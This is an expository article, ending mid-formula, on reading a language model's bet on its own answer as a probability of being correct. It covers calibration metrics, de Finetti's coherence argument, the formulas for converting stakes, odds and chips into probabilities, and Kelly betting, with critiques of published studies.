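# Reading a language model's bet on its own answer as a probability of being correct

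## Confidence, calibration and the idea of measuring belief by a bet

A language model's confidence in an answer is the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. Researchers measure this in several ways. One method, based on an old idea from the philosophy of probability, is to offer the model a bet on its own answer and convert the amount it will risk into a number between zero and one.

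Suppose a researcher asks a model what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the model answers 1494. The researcher then asks it to bet from 0 to 100 points on that answer, and it bets 70. An analyst divides the stake (70) by the cap, the largest stake the rules allow (100), to get an implied probability of 0.70. The probability is implied because the analyst inferred it from the bet and the model never stated it. After a few hundred such questions, the analyst can check whether the answers marked 0.70 were right about 70% of the time.

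The researcher never told the model what it would win if 1494 was right or lose if it was wrong. Without those payoffs, dividing the 70 points by 100 to get a 70% probability is only a convention.

### Three usual ways to read confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how sure it is. The reply is called stated confidence, and it can be a percentage or in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper, used a prompt with ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and showed the model the range for each. Other researchers assign numbers to the model's words afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven phrases evenly between 0 and 1, so that "high" became 0.83. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues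 (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took their values from a survey that asked 123 people what such phrases meant to them. Even this simple method therefore often requires the analyst to choose how to convert words into numbers.

A second reading uses the probabilities behind the model's words rather than the words themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the analyst can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. When the options are whole phrases, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) averages the logarithms of the token probabilities within each option, exponentiates the averages, and divides each result by their total so that they sum to one. The largest of these values is the confidence. For open questions, a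 method called P(True) has the model answer first and then asks it whether that answer is true. The analyst takes the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

Some evidence suggests that these quantities are more than a by-product of text generation. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) examined four models that handle both images and text, on three perceptual tasks and one memory task. The gap between the competing answers' scores behaved as a confidence signal should under a theory of statistical decision-making. The practical obstacle is that many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities.

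The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give 1494, the confidence is 0.7. This works on any model but takes more queries, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra samples for each of 100 trivia questions with two model families. All the samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

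### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure can be good in two different ways. It is calibrated if its numbers match how often the answers are right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones, even if the numbers don't match those frequencies.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

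$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A perfect score is zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, it doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. Researchers who care about that also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

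The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *f* in an answer and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a lower score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

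The standard measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A confidence measure that ranks answers at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

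A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and assigns 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and accepting only answers above 0.9 would exclude all the wrong ones. But its confidence is 0.05 too low on the right answers and 0.85 too high on the wrong ones, which gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Its Brier score is about 0.29. If a second model assigns 0.60 to all ten answers, its ECE is zero, because 60% of them are right, and its Brier score is better, at 0.24. However, its AUROC is 0.5, and its scores don't help in deciding which answers to believe.

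AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any conversion from points to probabilities that keeps larger bets above smaller ones. Such a conversion can still produce badly calibrated probabilities. If a model's bets rank its answers well, that is evidence that the bets carry information about correctness, but not that a 70-point bet means a 0.70 probability of being correct.

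### Why researchers look beyond stated confidence

A common complaint is that language models overstate their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct.

The average hides a pattern also found in people, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Almost all the models were underconfident on the two easiest question sets, and the overall overconfidence came from the hard ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess would be correct to within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the true probability,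 from American life tables, was 9.6%. Michael and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence, so a noisy confidence signal will look too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The effect also varies between language models. Over the whole life-expectancy task, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

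Training seems to be part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the ECE of the token probabilities by about 0.13 on average. When the prompt presented an answer as the model's own, the model's stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher than when the same answer came from the user, an effect they call ownership bias. This makes it harder to read confidence as a judgement about the answer itself.

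Results on newer models are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that search for evidence before answering, reports that OpenAI's model stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which tested whether models could name the author of a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time, while the Claude models stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person at 80% confidence or more in only 0.3% of its answers. Overstatement is thus common but far from universal. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, locates it mostly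 in smaller models and, for larger ones, in difficult tasks.

The alternatives aren't clearly better either. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually discriminate better than stated confidence. Tian and colleagues, testing 2023 models, found stated confidence better calibrated than answer frequencies over ten samples. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with answer frequencies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was better calibrated than the stated percentage in all six of their instruction-tuned models, with 0.19 against 0.68 for the larger Qwen3. But they asked each model about all four options of every question, three of them wrong, which heavily penalizes a model inclined to agree with whatever answer it sees. In a trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956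 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement across samples. Those figures rest on only nine and eight errors, so the exact values deserve little weight. In the same experiment, switching between equivalent prompts about the same fixed answers shifted stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Betting is appealing because it requires the model to make a decision, while the other methods require only a description of its confidence. A model gives up nothing by writing that it is "95% sure." Steyvers and Peters point to a parallel in animal research. A rat cannot report a percentage, but it will wait longer for food when its choice was more likely to have been right, and these waiting times match the confidence reports of humans and monkeys. The size of a model's stake could similarly indicate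 its confidence. However, the points are imaginary and the model has no use for them, so experiments are needed to test whether it treats them as worth keeping.

### Belief as a price

The idea that a bet can measure belief is about a century old. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued that a person's degree of belief has a numerical value, which can be measured by the odds at which the person will bet. He was answering John Maynard Keynes, who had held that most probabilities have no numerical value. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who had not read Ramsey, came to much the same view a few years later. *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) is the classic statement of it.

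Someone's degree of belief that the treaty dates from 1494 can be measured with a ticket that pays 100 points if it does and nothing if it does not. The person names a price for the ticket, and the other party then decides whether the person must buy or sell it at that price. If the price is 70, the degree of belief is 0.70.

The number is informative because the person who names it must be willing to either buy or sell at that price. If he knew he would be the buyer, he would name a low price, and if he knew he would be the seller, he would name a high one. If his probability is *p*, the ticket is worth 100*p* points to him on average. At any lower price he loses on average when the other party makes him sell, and at any higher price he loses on average when the other party makes him buy, so 100*p* is the only price at which he expects no loss either way.

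De Finetti then asked how a person must set prices to avoid a sure loss. Suppose someone prices the 1494 ticket at 70 and a second ticket, which pays 100 if the treaty does *not* date from 1494, at 40. The other party sells him both for 110 points. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he gets 100 back and loses 10 points whatever the treaty's date. If he had priced them at 60 and 30, the other party would have bought both from him for 90, and he would have had to pay out 100. He avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 100, and similar arguments yield the other basic rules of probability. Prices that permit no sure loss are called coherent.

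Language models do not always meet this standard. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability on every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the numbers when they did not sum to one. Even coherent probabilities can be wrong. Someone who prices the 1494 ticket at 2 and its opposite at 98 is coherent but badly mistaken, so an analyst still has to compare the prices with what turns out to be true.

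Ramsey also saw that bets for money measure belief imperfectly. A hundred pounds may mean less to a rich man than to a poor one, and some people enjoy or dislike betting regardless of the odds. Both can make the price someone will pay for a bet differ from the price that matches their belief.

### The price of a bet and its size

In de Finetti's procedure, the experimenter fixes the payout of a ticket and the bettor names its price. In most experiments with language models, the experimenter fixes the terms of the bet, or leaves them vague, and the model chooses how much to stake.

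A price and a stake can be the same number but imply different probabilities. If 70 is the price at which the model would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 100 if 1494 is right, then its probability is 0.70, by the argument above. If 70 is instead a stake at even odds, the model gains 70 points if 1494 is right and loses 70 if it is wrong. A bettor who is 60% sure gains an average of 0.2 points for every point staked, so if it cares only about average points it should stake the full 100, as should a bettor who is 95% sure. A bettor who stakes 70 is holding back, by an amount that depends on its attitude to risk as well as its belief. An analyst therefore needs the ticket's payout to interpret a price, but needs the odds, the cap and the bettor's attitude to risk to interpret a stake. In the Tordesillas exchange, the analyst knew only the cap.

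## Converting a stake or odds into a number between zero and one

A bet can be converted into a number using only the cap, and many published conversions use nothing else. The arithmetic is simple in every betting format, but in each one some ordinary replies convert to absurd probabilities.

### A stake divided by its cap

The Tordesillas bet had this format. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, used it with sixteen models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several from the Llama 3 family, and asked them to bet 1 to 10 points on each answer at even odds. For a stake *s* and a cap *S*, the conversion is

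$$p = \frac{s}{S}$$

A bet of 7 becomes 0.70. But Wang's rules do not allow a bet of zero, so the lowest possible value is 0.10. To use the whole range, an analyst subtracts the minimum from both numbers:

$$p = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{S - s_{\min}}$$

The formula (*s* − 1)/9 converts a bet of 7 to 0.67 and a bet of 1 to 0. Wang reports normalizing the bets to the range from 0 to 1 before computing calibration error and Brier scores, which could mean either this formula or *s*/10. The two results differ by (10 − *s*)/90, which is 0 at a bet of 10 and 0.10 at a bet of 1. The choice hardly matters for a model that nearly always bets high, but it can shift the calibration error by several hundredths for a model that often bets the minimum.

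In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated in pairs and privately bet from 0 to 100 on winning. The prompt told them to think of the bets as dollars. The researchers again divided each bet by the cap, here 100, and read the result as a probability of victory. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides' final bets were 75 or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, since only one side can win.

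That conclusion depends on converting the stakes to probabilities. Two opposing debaters cannot both have a 0.75 probability of winning, but they could both stake 75 dollars while rating their chances at 50%, because they liked to gamble. In another of the study's conditions, the prompt told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and their opening bets averaged 50.0, which suggests that they treated their bets as probabilities. Averages for individual models varied, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36 and GPT-4o mini at 57.

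### A stake divided by the bankroll

If the bettor has a running balance, the analyst can divide the stake by that balance instead. A model that holds 1,000 points and bets 300 has a stake fraction of 0.30. If it loses, the same fraction of its remaining 700 points is a bet of 210. The Kelly rule, the best-known rule for sizing bets, prescribes what fraction of the balance to bet. Even for a bettor who follows the rule exactly, that fraction does not generally equal the probability of being correct.

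Dividing a stake by the maximum allowed (the cap) can give a very different number from dividing it by the bankroll. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max bet on whether other models had answered mathematical and logical questions correctly. Each bettor started with 1,000,000 imaginary coins and could stake 1 to 100,000 on each prediction. A stake of 40,000 was 0.40 of the cap and 0.04 of the opening bankroll. By the start of the last round, the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million, so the same stake was still 0.40 of the cap but only about 0.009 of the bankroll. A bettor whose confidence had not changed could keep only one of these fractions constant.

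A shared budget distorts both of them. Todasco's bettors placed 150 bets in each round, and the total could not exceed the bankroll. The average stake in the first round could therefore be at most 6,667 coins, less than 7% of the cap. Even a bettor certain of all 150 predictions would have had an average implied probability below 0.07, while the models' predictions in that round were right 75.3% of the time. The budget also makes every stake depend on the other questions in the batch. If a model is already betting its whole bankroll and the researcher adds ten questions it is sure of, it must cut its other stakes to bet on the new questions, even though it is no less sure of its original predictions.

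Some stakes carried no information. In the first round of one run, Qwen bet the minimum of 1 coin on every prediction and was right 70% of the time. Dividing each stake by the cap gives 0.00001, and because the stakes are equal, they can't be used to rank the predictions either.

### Stated odds

Odds need neither a cap nor a bankroll. Someone who gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of an answer expects it to be right three times for every time it is wrong, so three times in four. For odds of *a* to *b* in favour,

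$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

However, British bookmakers usually quote odds *against*. A horse at 4 to 1 pays four pounds in profit for every pound staked, which is a fair price if the horse wins one race in five. If a model gives its odds as "1 to 4," an analyst who reads them as odds in favour computes 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and one who reads them as odds against computes 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. The analyst cannot tell from the reply alone which reading is right. The two results always add up to one, so a misreading turns a confident answer into an equally doubtful one, unless the odds are 1 to 1, which give 0.5 either way.

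Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that three 2024 models seemed to interpret the word "odds" differently, so they inverted all odds below 1 to make the replies comparable. That turns both "1 to 4" and "4 to 1" into 0.8. This is defensible for their yes-or-no questions, because a model that thought its answer more likely wrong than right should have given the other one. With four options, the best answer may have a probability of only 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3 in favour, and inverting those odds wrongly gives 0.6. It is safer to ask the model how many times it expects to be right for every time it is wrong.

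Odds also space the probabilities unevenly. Odds of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 to 1 in favour correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.91. A model that only uses whole-number odds "to 1" cannot express a probability between 0.50 and 0.67, and has to write "99 to 1" to express 0.99.

### Chips divided among the options

On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can instead give the model a pile of chips to spread over all the options. If option *i* receives *x*ᵢ chips, its implied probability is its share of the total:

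$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

If a model splits 100 chips 55, 25, 15 and 5 among four options, the option with the most chips has a probability of 0.55. A model with no basis for choosing can put 25 chips on each option, which gives 0.25, the correct probability for a blind guess.

Researchers have mostly asked models directly to divide probability among the options, without calling this a bet. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied scoring schemes from educational testing to 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one scheme, personal point allocation, the model assigns a probability to every option. The study also checked whether the option a model chose in an ordinary test received the largest probability, or tied for it. Larger models and those that reason at length were generally more consistent. When another option received a larger probability than the chosen one,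 the analyst has to decide which counts as the model's answer before reading off its confidence.

Dividing scores by their total can hide information. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) had GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 nano, score each option separately from 0 to 1, then rescaled the scores to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives four options 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 because none of them looks right. Dividing by the total of 0.5 raises the top score from 0.2 to 0.4. This correction is reasonable if one of the options must be correct, but otherwise it overstates the confidence the model expressed.

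That second case is common when a model has to propose the options itself. A prompt in *BAS* (2026) requires a fixed number of candidate answers, with probabilities that sum to 1 across them. If a model gives one date a 30% chance and another 20%, this format forces it to report something like 0.6 and 0.4. A prompt in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring "None of the above" as one of the answers, so the same model can report 0.3 and 0.2 for the dates and 0.5 for "None of the above".

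### What a stake of zero means

If a model may decline to bet, dividing its stake by the cap converts a refusal into a probability of 0, which means that the answer is certainly wrong. That is almost always too low. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so a refusal to bet on such a guess should be converted to 0.25.

The usual remedy is to start the scale at the chance level *c*, the probability that a blind guess is correct. With *f* for the stake as a fraction of the cap,

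$$p = c + (1 - c)f$$

With two options this is 0.5 + 0.5*f*, and with four it is 0.25 + 0.75*f*.

| Stake out of 100 | Stake over cap | Rescaled, two options | Rescaled, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the smallest permitted bet is above zero, *f* is the fraction after subtracting the minimum, so a bet of 1 on Wang's scale would mean a guess.

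The formula has a counterpart in examinations. Under negative marking, one of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, a right answer to a question with *n* options earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1/(*n* − 1) and a blank earns nothing. A student whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p - \frac{1-p}{n-1} = \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

points. The right-hand side is the rescaling formula solved for *f*, with *c* = 1/*n*. Rescaling therefore treats the stake fraction as the answer's expected mark, which is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for a certainty.

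Reading a zero stake as chance-level accuracy makes sense only if the model stops betting exactly when its answer is no better than a guess, and many payoff rules favor stopping at a higher probability. At even odds, an answer that is 40% likely to be right loses points on average at any stake, so a model that maximizes its expected score should bet nothing on it. On a four-option question, a zero stake could then mean any probability from 0.25 to 0.5, and no formula can recover which.

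Rescaled confidence also cannot fall below chance, although accuracy can. When Pawitan and Holmes asked Mistral Large 2 to think again about questions with two possible answers, the answers it changed were right 36% of the time on one task and 32% on the other. Rescaling would give each of those answers a probability of at least 0.5.

The chance level should also match each question rather than the average for the whole set. Pawitan and Holmes's statistical puzzles have an average chance level of 0.39, which is too low for questions with two options and too high for those with four. Setting it per question can change how the answers rank, so AUROC may change too. For example, a stake of 30 on a two-option question becomes 0.65, while a stake of 45 on a four-option question becomes 0.59, so the smaller stake implies the higher confidence.

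On an open question, such as the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, a blind guess is almost never right, so the chance level is close to zero and rescaling does not solve the original problem.

### Changes in the number without a change in belief

A model that sets its stake in points may bet 70 whether the cap is 100 or 200, so its implied probability (the stake divided by the cap) falls from 0.70 to 0.35 when only the cap has changed. A model that stakes a fraction of the cap would raise its bet to 140 and stay at 0.70. Analysts cannot distinguish the two using a single cap.

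The best evidence on such effects concerns stated confidence rather than bets. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other models, with a seventh for some comparisons, to rate their confidence on scales with different limits. They converted the ratings with the same formula that subtracts the minimum from a stake. Models write both bets and ratings as numbers, so the same habits may well affect bets, though Dai and Wang did not test this.

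On the standard scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers, and its three most common answers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Nearly all the replies were multiples of five. If stakes cluster in the same way, the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 may reflect a tendency to give certain numbers as much as a difference in confidence.

When the ends of the scale changed, the models did not adjust their replies in proportion. On a scale from 60 to 100, the replies still clustered near the top. A reply of 90 converts to 0.90 on the standard scale but to (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 on this one. On a scale from 3 to 38, some replies were out of range, including 8.6% of GPT-5.2's and 21.2% of those from Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the six main models. A reply of 50 on that scale converts to 1.34, which is not a probability, so the analyst must discard it or lower it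 to 1.

Bunching at the maximum is a greater problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 in 68.4% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right. The gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy on those answers, multiplied by their share of the total, is 0.14, close to the model's entire calibration error of 0.15. With bets, a cap also hides any willingness to stake more. If the cap is 100 points, a model that would have risked 500 stakes the same amount as one that would have risked only 100, and the formula converts both stakes to a probability of 1.

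Restricting bets to whole numbers also loses information. On Wang's scale, a model that is 75% sure has to bet 7 or 8, so dividing by the cap gives a probability that is off by 0.05. *Check The Scoreboard* uses a coarser scheme, with three confidence levels and higher payoffs at higher levels. Dividing the level by three gives 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00, but a model that maximizes its average score should choose the top level whenever it is more than 80% sure. A coarser scale can still work better than a finer one. In Dai and Wang's comparison, ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100 for all seven models, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2.

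The table gives the conversions with the assumption each one makes about the bettor.

| Format | Formula | Tacit assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Stake *s* with cap *S* | *s*/*S* | The stake rises in proportion to the probability, and a refusal to bet means the answer is certainly wrong |
| Stake with a non-zero minimum | (*s* − min)/(*S* − min) | The smallest bet means the answer is certainly wrong |
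| Stake fraction *f* with chance level *c* | *c* + (1 − *c*)*f* | The bettor stops betting exactly when its answer is no better than a guess |
| Stake *s* from bankroll *B* | *s*/*B* | The bettor risks a share of its holdings equal to its probability, and other bets do not compete for them |
| Odds of *a* to *b* | *a*/(*a* + *b*) | The bettor means odds in favour and considers them fair |
| Chips *x*ᵢ on each option | *x*ᵢ/total | The bettor divides its chips in proportion to its beliefs, and the right answer is among the options |

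## What stake a rational bettor would choose

To test these assumptions, we can work out what a bettor with a known belief would stake. Suppose the bettor thinks its answer is right with probability *p*, knows the payoffs, and chooses the stake that is best for it. For a single bet at fixed odds, that stake divided by the cap does not always equal *p*, so the usual conversion can be wrong, by an amount that depends on how the bettor values its gains.

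### A bettor that maximizes its average points

At even odds, a bettor that stakes *s* points wins *s* with probability *p* and loses *s* with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected gain is

$$ps - (1-p)s = s(2p-1)$$

If *p* is above 1/2, every extra point staked raises the expected gain, so the best stake is the cap. If *p* is below 1/2, the best stake is the minimum. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) points out that a tiny edge is enough. A bettor that is 51% sure therefore stakes as much as one that is 99% sure, and the stake shows only whether *p* is above or below 1/2. Other odds only move the threshold. If each point staked wins *b* points, the bettor stakes the cap whenever *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *b*), which is 0.25 at odds of 3 to 1.

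Under Wang's rules, which allowed bets of 1 to 10 points at even odds, a model that maximized its expected points would bet only 1 or 10. A model that bet 7 was not maximizing its expected points. It may have been avoiding risk, or it may have treated the bet as a confidence rating out of ten. Dividing the bet by 10 to get a probability is justified only if the model treated it as a rating.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, use the same payoff rule to score confidence. They gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and, after each answer, asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong, so the rating worked as a stake of up to 100 points at even odds. But the models were not told about the payoffs, so their ratings are stated confidence rather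 than deliberate bets.

The table compares each model's score with what it would have earned by replying 100 every time.

| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Actual score | Score for always replying 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 |

Gemini would have earned five points more by replying 100 every time, which would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its high score therefore doesn't show that it gave more confidence to right answers, contrary to Saadat and Nemzer's interpretation. A perfectly calibrated constant reply of 84.5, Gemini's accuracy, would have earned only 11,661. Llama had 54 more wrong answers than right ones, so a constant reply of 33, slightly below its accuracy of 36.5%, would have scored −1,782, almost exactly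 its actual score. Its negative score therefore doesn't show the systematic overconfidence that Saadat and Nemzer infer from it.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each earned more than any constant reply could have, so both must have given higher confidence, on average, to the answers they got right, which is evidence of discrimination. Their scores don't show that they were calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right.

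### The Kelly rule

The classic reason for staking less than the maximum comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which considers a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests his winnings. Suppose he bets at even odds and wins each bet with probability *p*, where *p* is greater than 1/2. If he stakes everything each time, his average capital after *N* bets is (2*p*)ᴺ times what he started with, and no other strategy gives a higher average. But a single loss ruins him. With *p* = 0.6 and ten bets, the average is 6.2 times the starting capital, while the chance of ruin is 99.4%. The average is high only because the few gamblers who win all ten bets end up with 1,024 times their money.

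Suppose instead that he stakes a fraction *f* of his current bankroll each time. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long series of bets he wins a share *p* of them, so the logarithm of his bankroll grows per bet by

$$G(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), and therefore

$$f = 2p - 1, \qquad p = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

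At even odds, a bettor following the Kelly rule that is 70% sure of its answer should stake 40% of its bankroll. An analyst who reads that fraction as the probability of being correct gets 0.40 instead of 0.70. If the bettor's probability *p* is at least 1/2, the stake fraction is lower than *p* by 1 − *p*, so the error is largest at *p* = 1/2 and disappears only at certainty. Below *p* = 1/2 the bettor stakes nothing.

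When *p* = 0.6, the Kelly stake is 20% of the bettor's money. In the coin game described in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), players start with $25 and bet on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. A Kelly bettor would first put $5 on heads, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang calculate the returns for the same probability in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008). Staking everything has an expected return of 20% per bet but leads to ruin, while the Kelly stake has an expected return of 4% and a long-run compound growth of 2% per bet.

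The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of the bankroll after each bet, so it also describes a bettor with logarithmic utility, for whom doubling the bankroll adds the same utility whatever its size. Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets when winnings are reinvested, not because of any assumption about the gambler's preferences. He showed that a gambler who stakes 2*p* − 1 will almost surely overtake one who always stakes some other fixed fraction.

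Kelly's argument fails when the bettor cannot reinvest. He gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and does not let him reinvest his winnings. That gambler should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Many bets offered to language models resemble this one. If each question comes with a fresh 100 points and the points are added up at the end, maximizing growth is no reason to stake less than 100 on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. An analyst could then infer a probability from a stake of 70 only if the model is risk-averse for some other reason and the analyst knows how risk-averse it is.

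*KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark of sequential betting, avoids this problem by making long-run logarithmic growth the agent's goal, so an analyst at least knows which rule the agent is supposed to follow.

The Kelly fraction is also a share of the bankroll, which may be much larger than the cap on a single stake. Todasco's bettors began with ten times the cap. With that bankroll and a single bet at even odds, a Kelly bettor would stake the cap whenever *p* was at least 0.55, so the stake would be the same at 0.55 as at 0.95. With a cap of 100 and a bankroll of 1,000, a stake of 40 is a fraction of 0.04, which implies a probability of 0.52.

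### Odds other than even

If each point staked wins *b* points, the Kelly stake given by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, is

$$f = \frac{bp - (1-p)}{b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+bf}{1+b}$$

The same bet can take the form of a ticket that pays 1 point if the answer is right and costs *q* = 1/(1 + *b*). In those terms,

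$$f = \frac{p-q}{1-q}, \qquad p = q + f(1-q)$$

A stake of 40% of the bankroll implies a probability of 0.55 at odds of 3 to 1, 0.70 at even odds, and 0.85 at odds of 1 to 3, where the bettor risks three points to win one. Dividing the stake by the cap gives 0.40 in every case.

The formula *q* + *f*(1 − *q*) is the rescaling that starts at the chance level, *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*, with the ticket price *q* in place of the chance level *c*. The rescaling otherwise lacks a justification, but it is exact for a Kelly bettor if *f* is a share of the bankroll and the odds are fair to a blind guesser. For a question with four options, those odds are 3 to 1. If the researcher offers even odds on the same question, the scale should start at 0.50 instead of 0.25.

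Some models can compute these stakes when told what to maximize. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) gave seven models $100 to bet on a fair coin, with heads priced at either 0.25 or 0.75, and told them to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility. A linear bettor should put all $100 on the underpriced side, and a logarithmic bettor should put (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or a third of the money, on it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best bet in all four cases. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small made the best bet under linear utility but missed the logarithmic stake by $8 to $21. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right side each time but the wrong amount, and Gemma 2 9B twice bet on the wrong side.

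The prompt for logarithmic utility also contained a mistake. One of its worked examples recommended a $13.3 bet on "No" for a trader who puts the probability of "Yes" at 0.15 when the market price is 0.25. This trader thinks "No" is 85% likely and can buy it at 0.75, so the Kelly stake is (0.85 − 0.75)/0.25 = 40% of the bankroll, or $40. The mistake did not mislead the three best models. Their success shows that they could apply the rule to a known probability, which is much easier than judging their own answers, but not that they would choose logarithmic utility if the prompt did not specify it.

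### One stake under several attitudes to risk

Linear and logarithmic utility belong to a larger family in which a single number, γ (gamma), measures the bettor's aversion to risk. The bettor values a bankroll *W* at *W*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), or at ln *W* when γ = 1. A γ of 0 is a linear bettor, and a higher γ means more caution. At even odds the best stake satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{1+f}{1-f}\right)^{\gamma}$$

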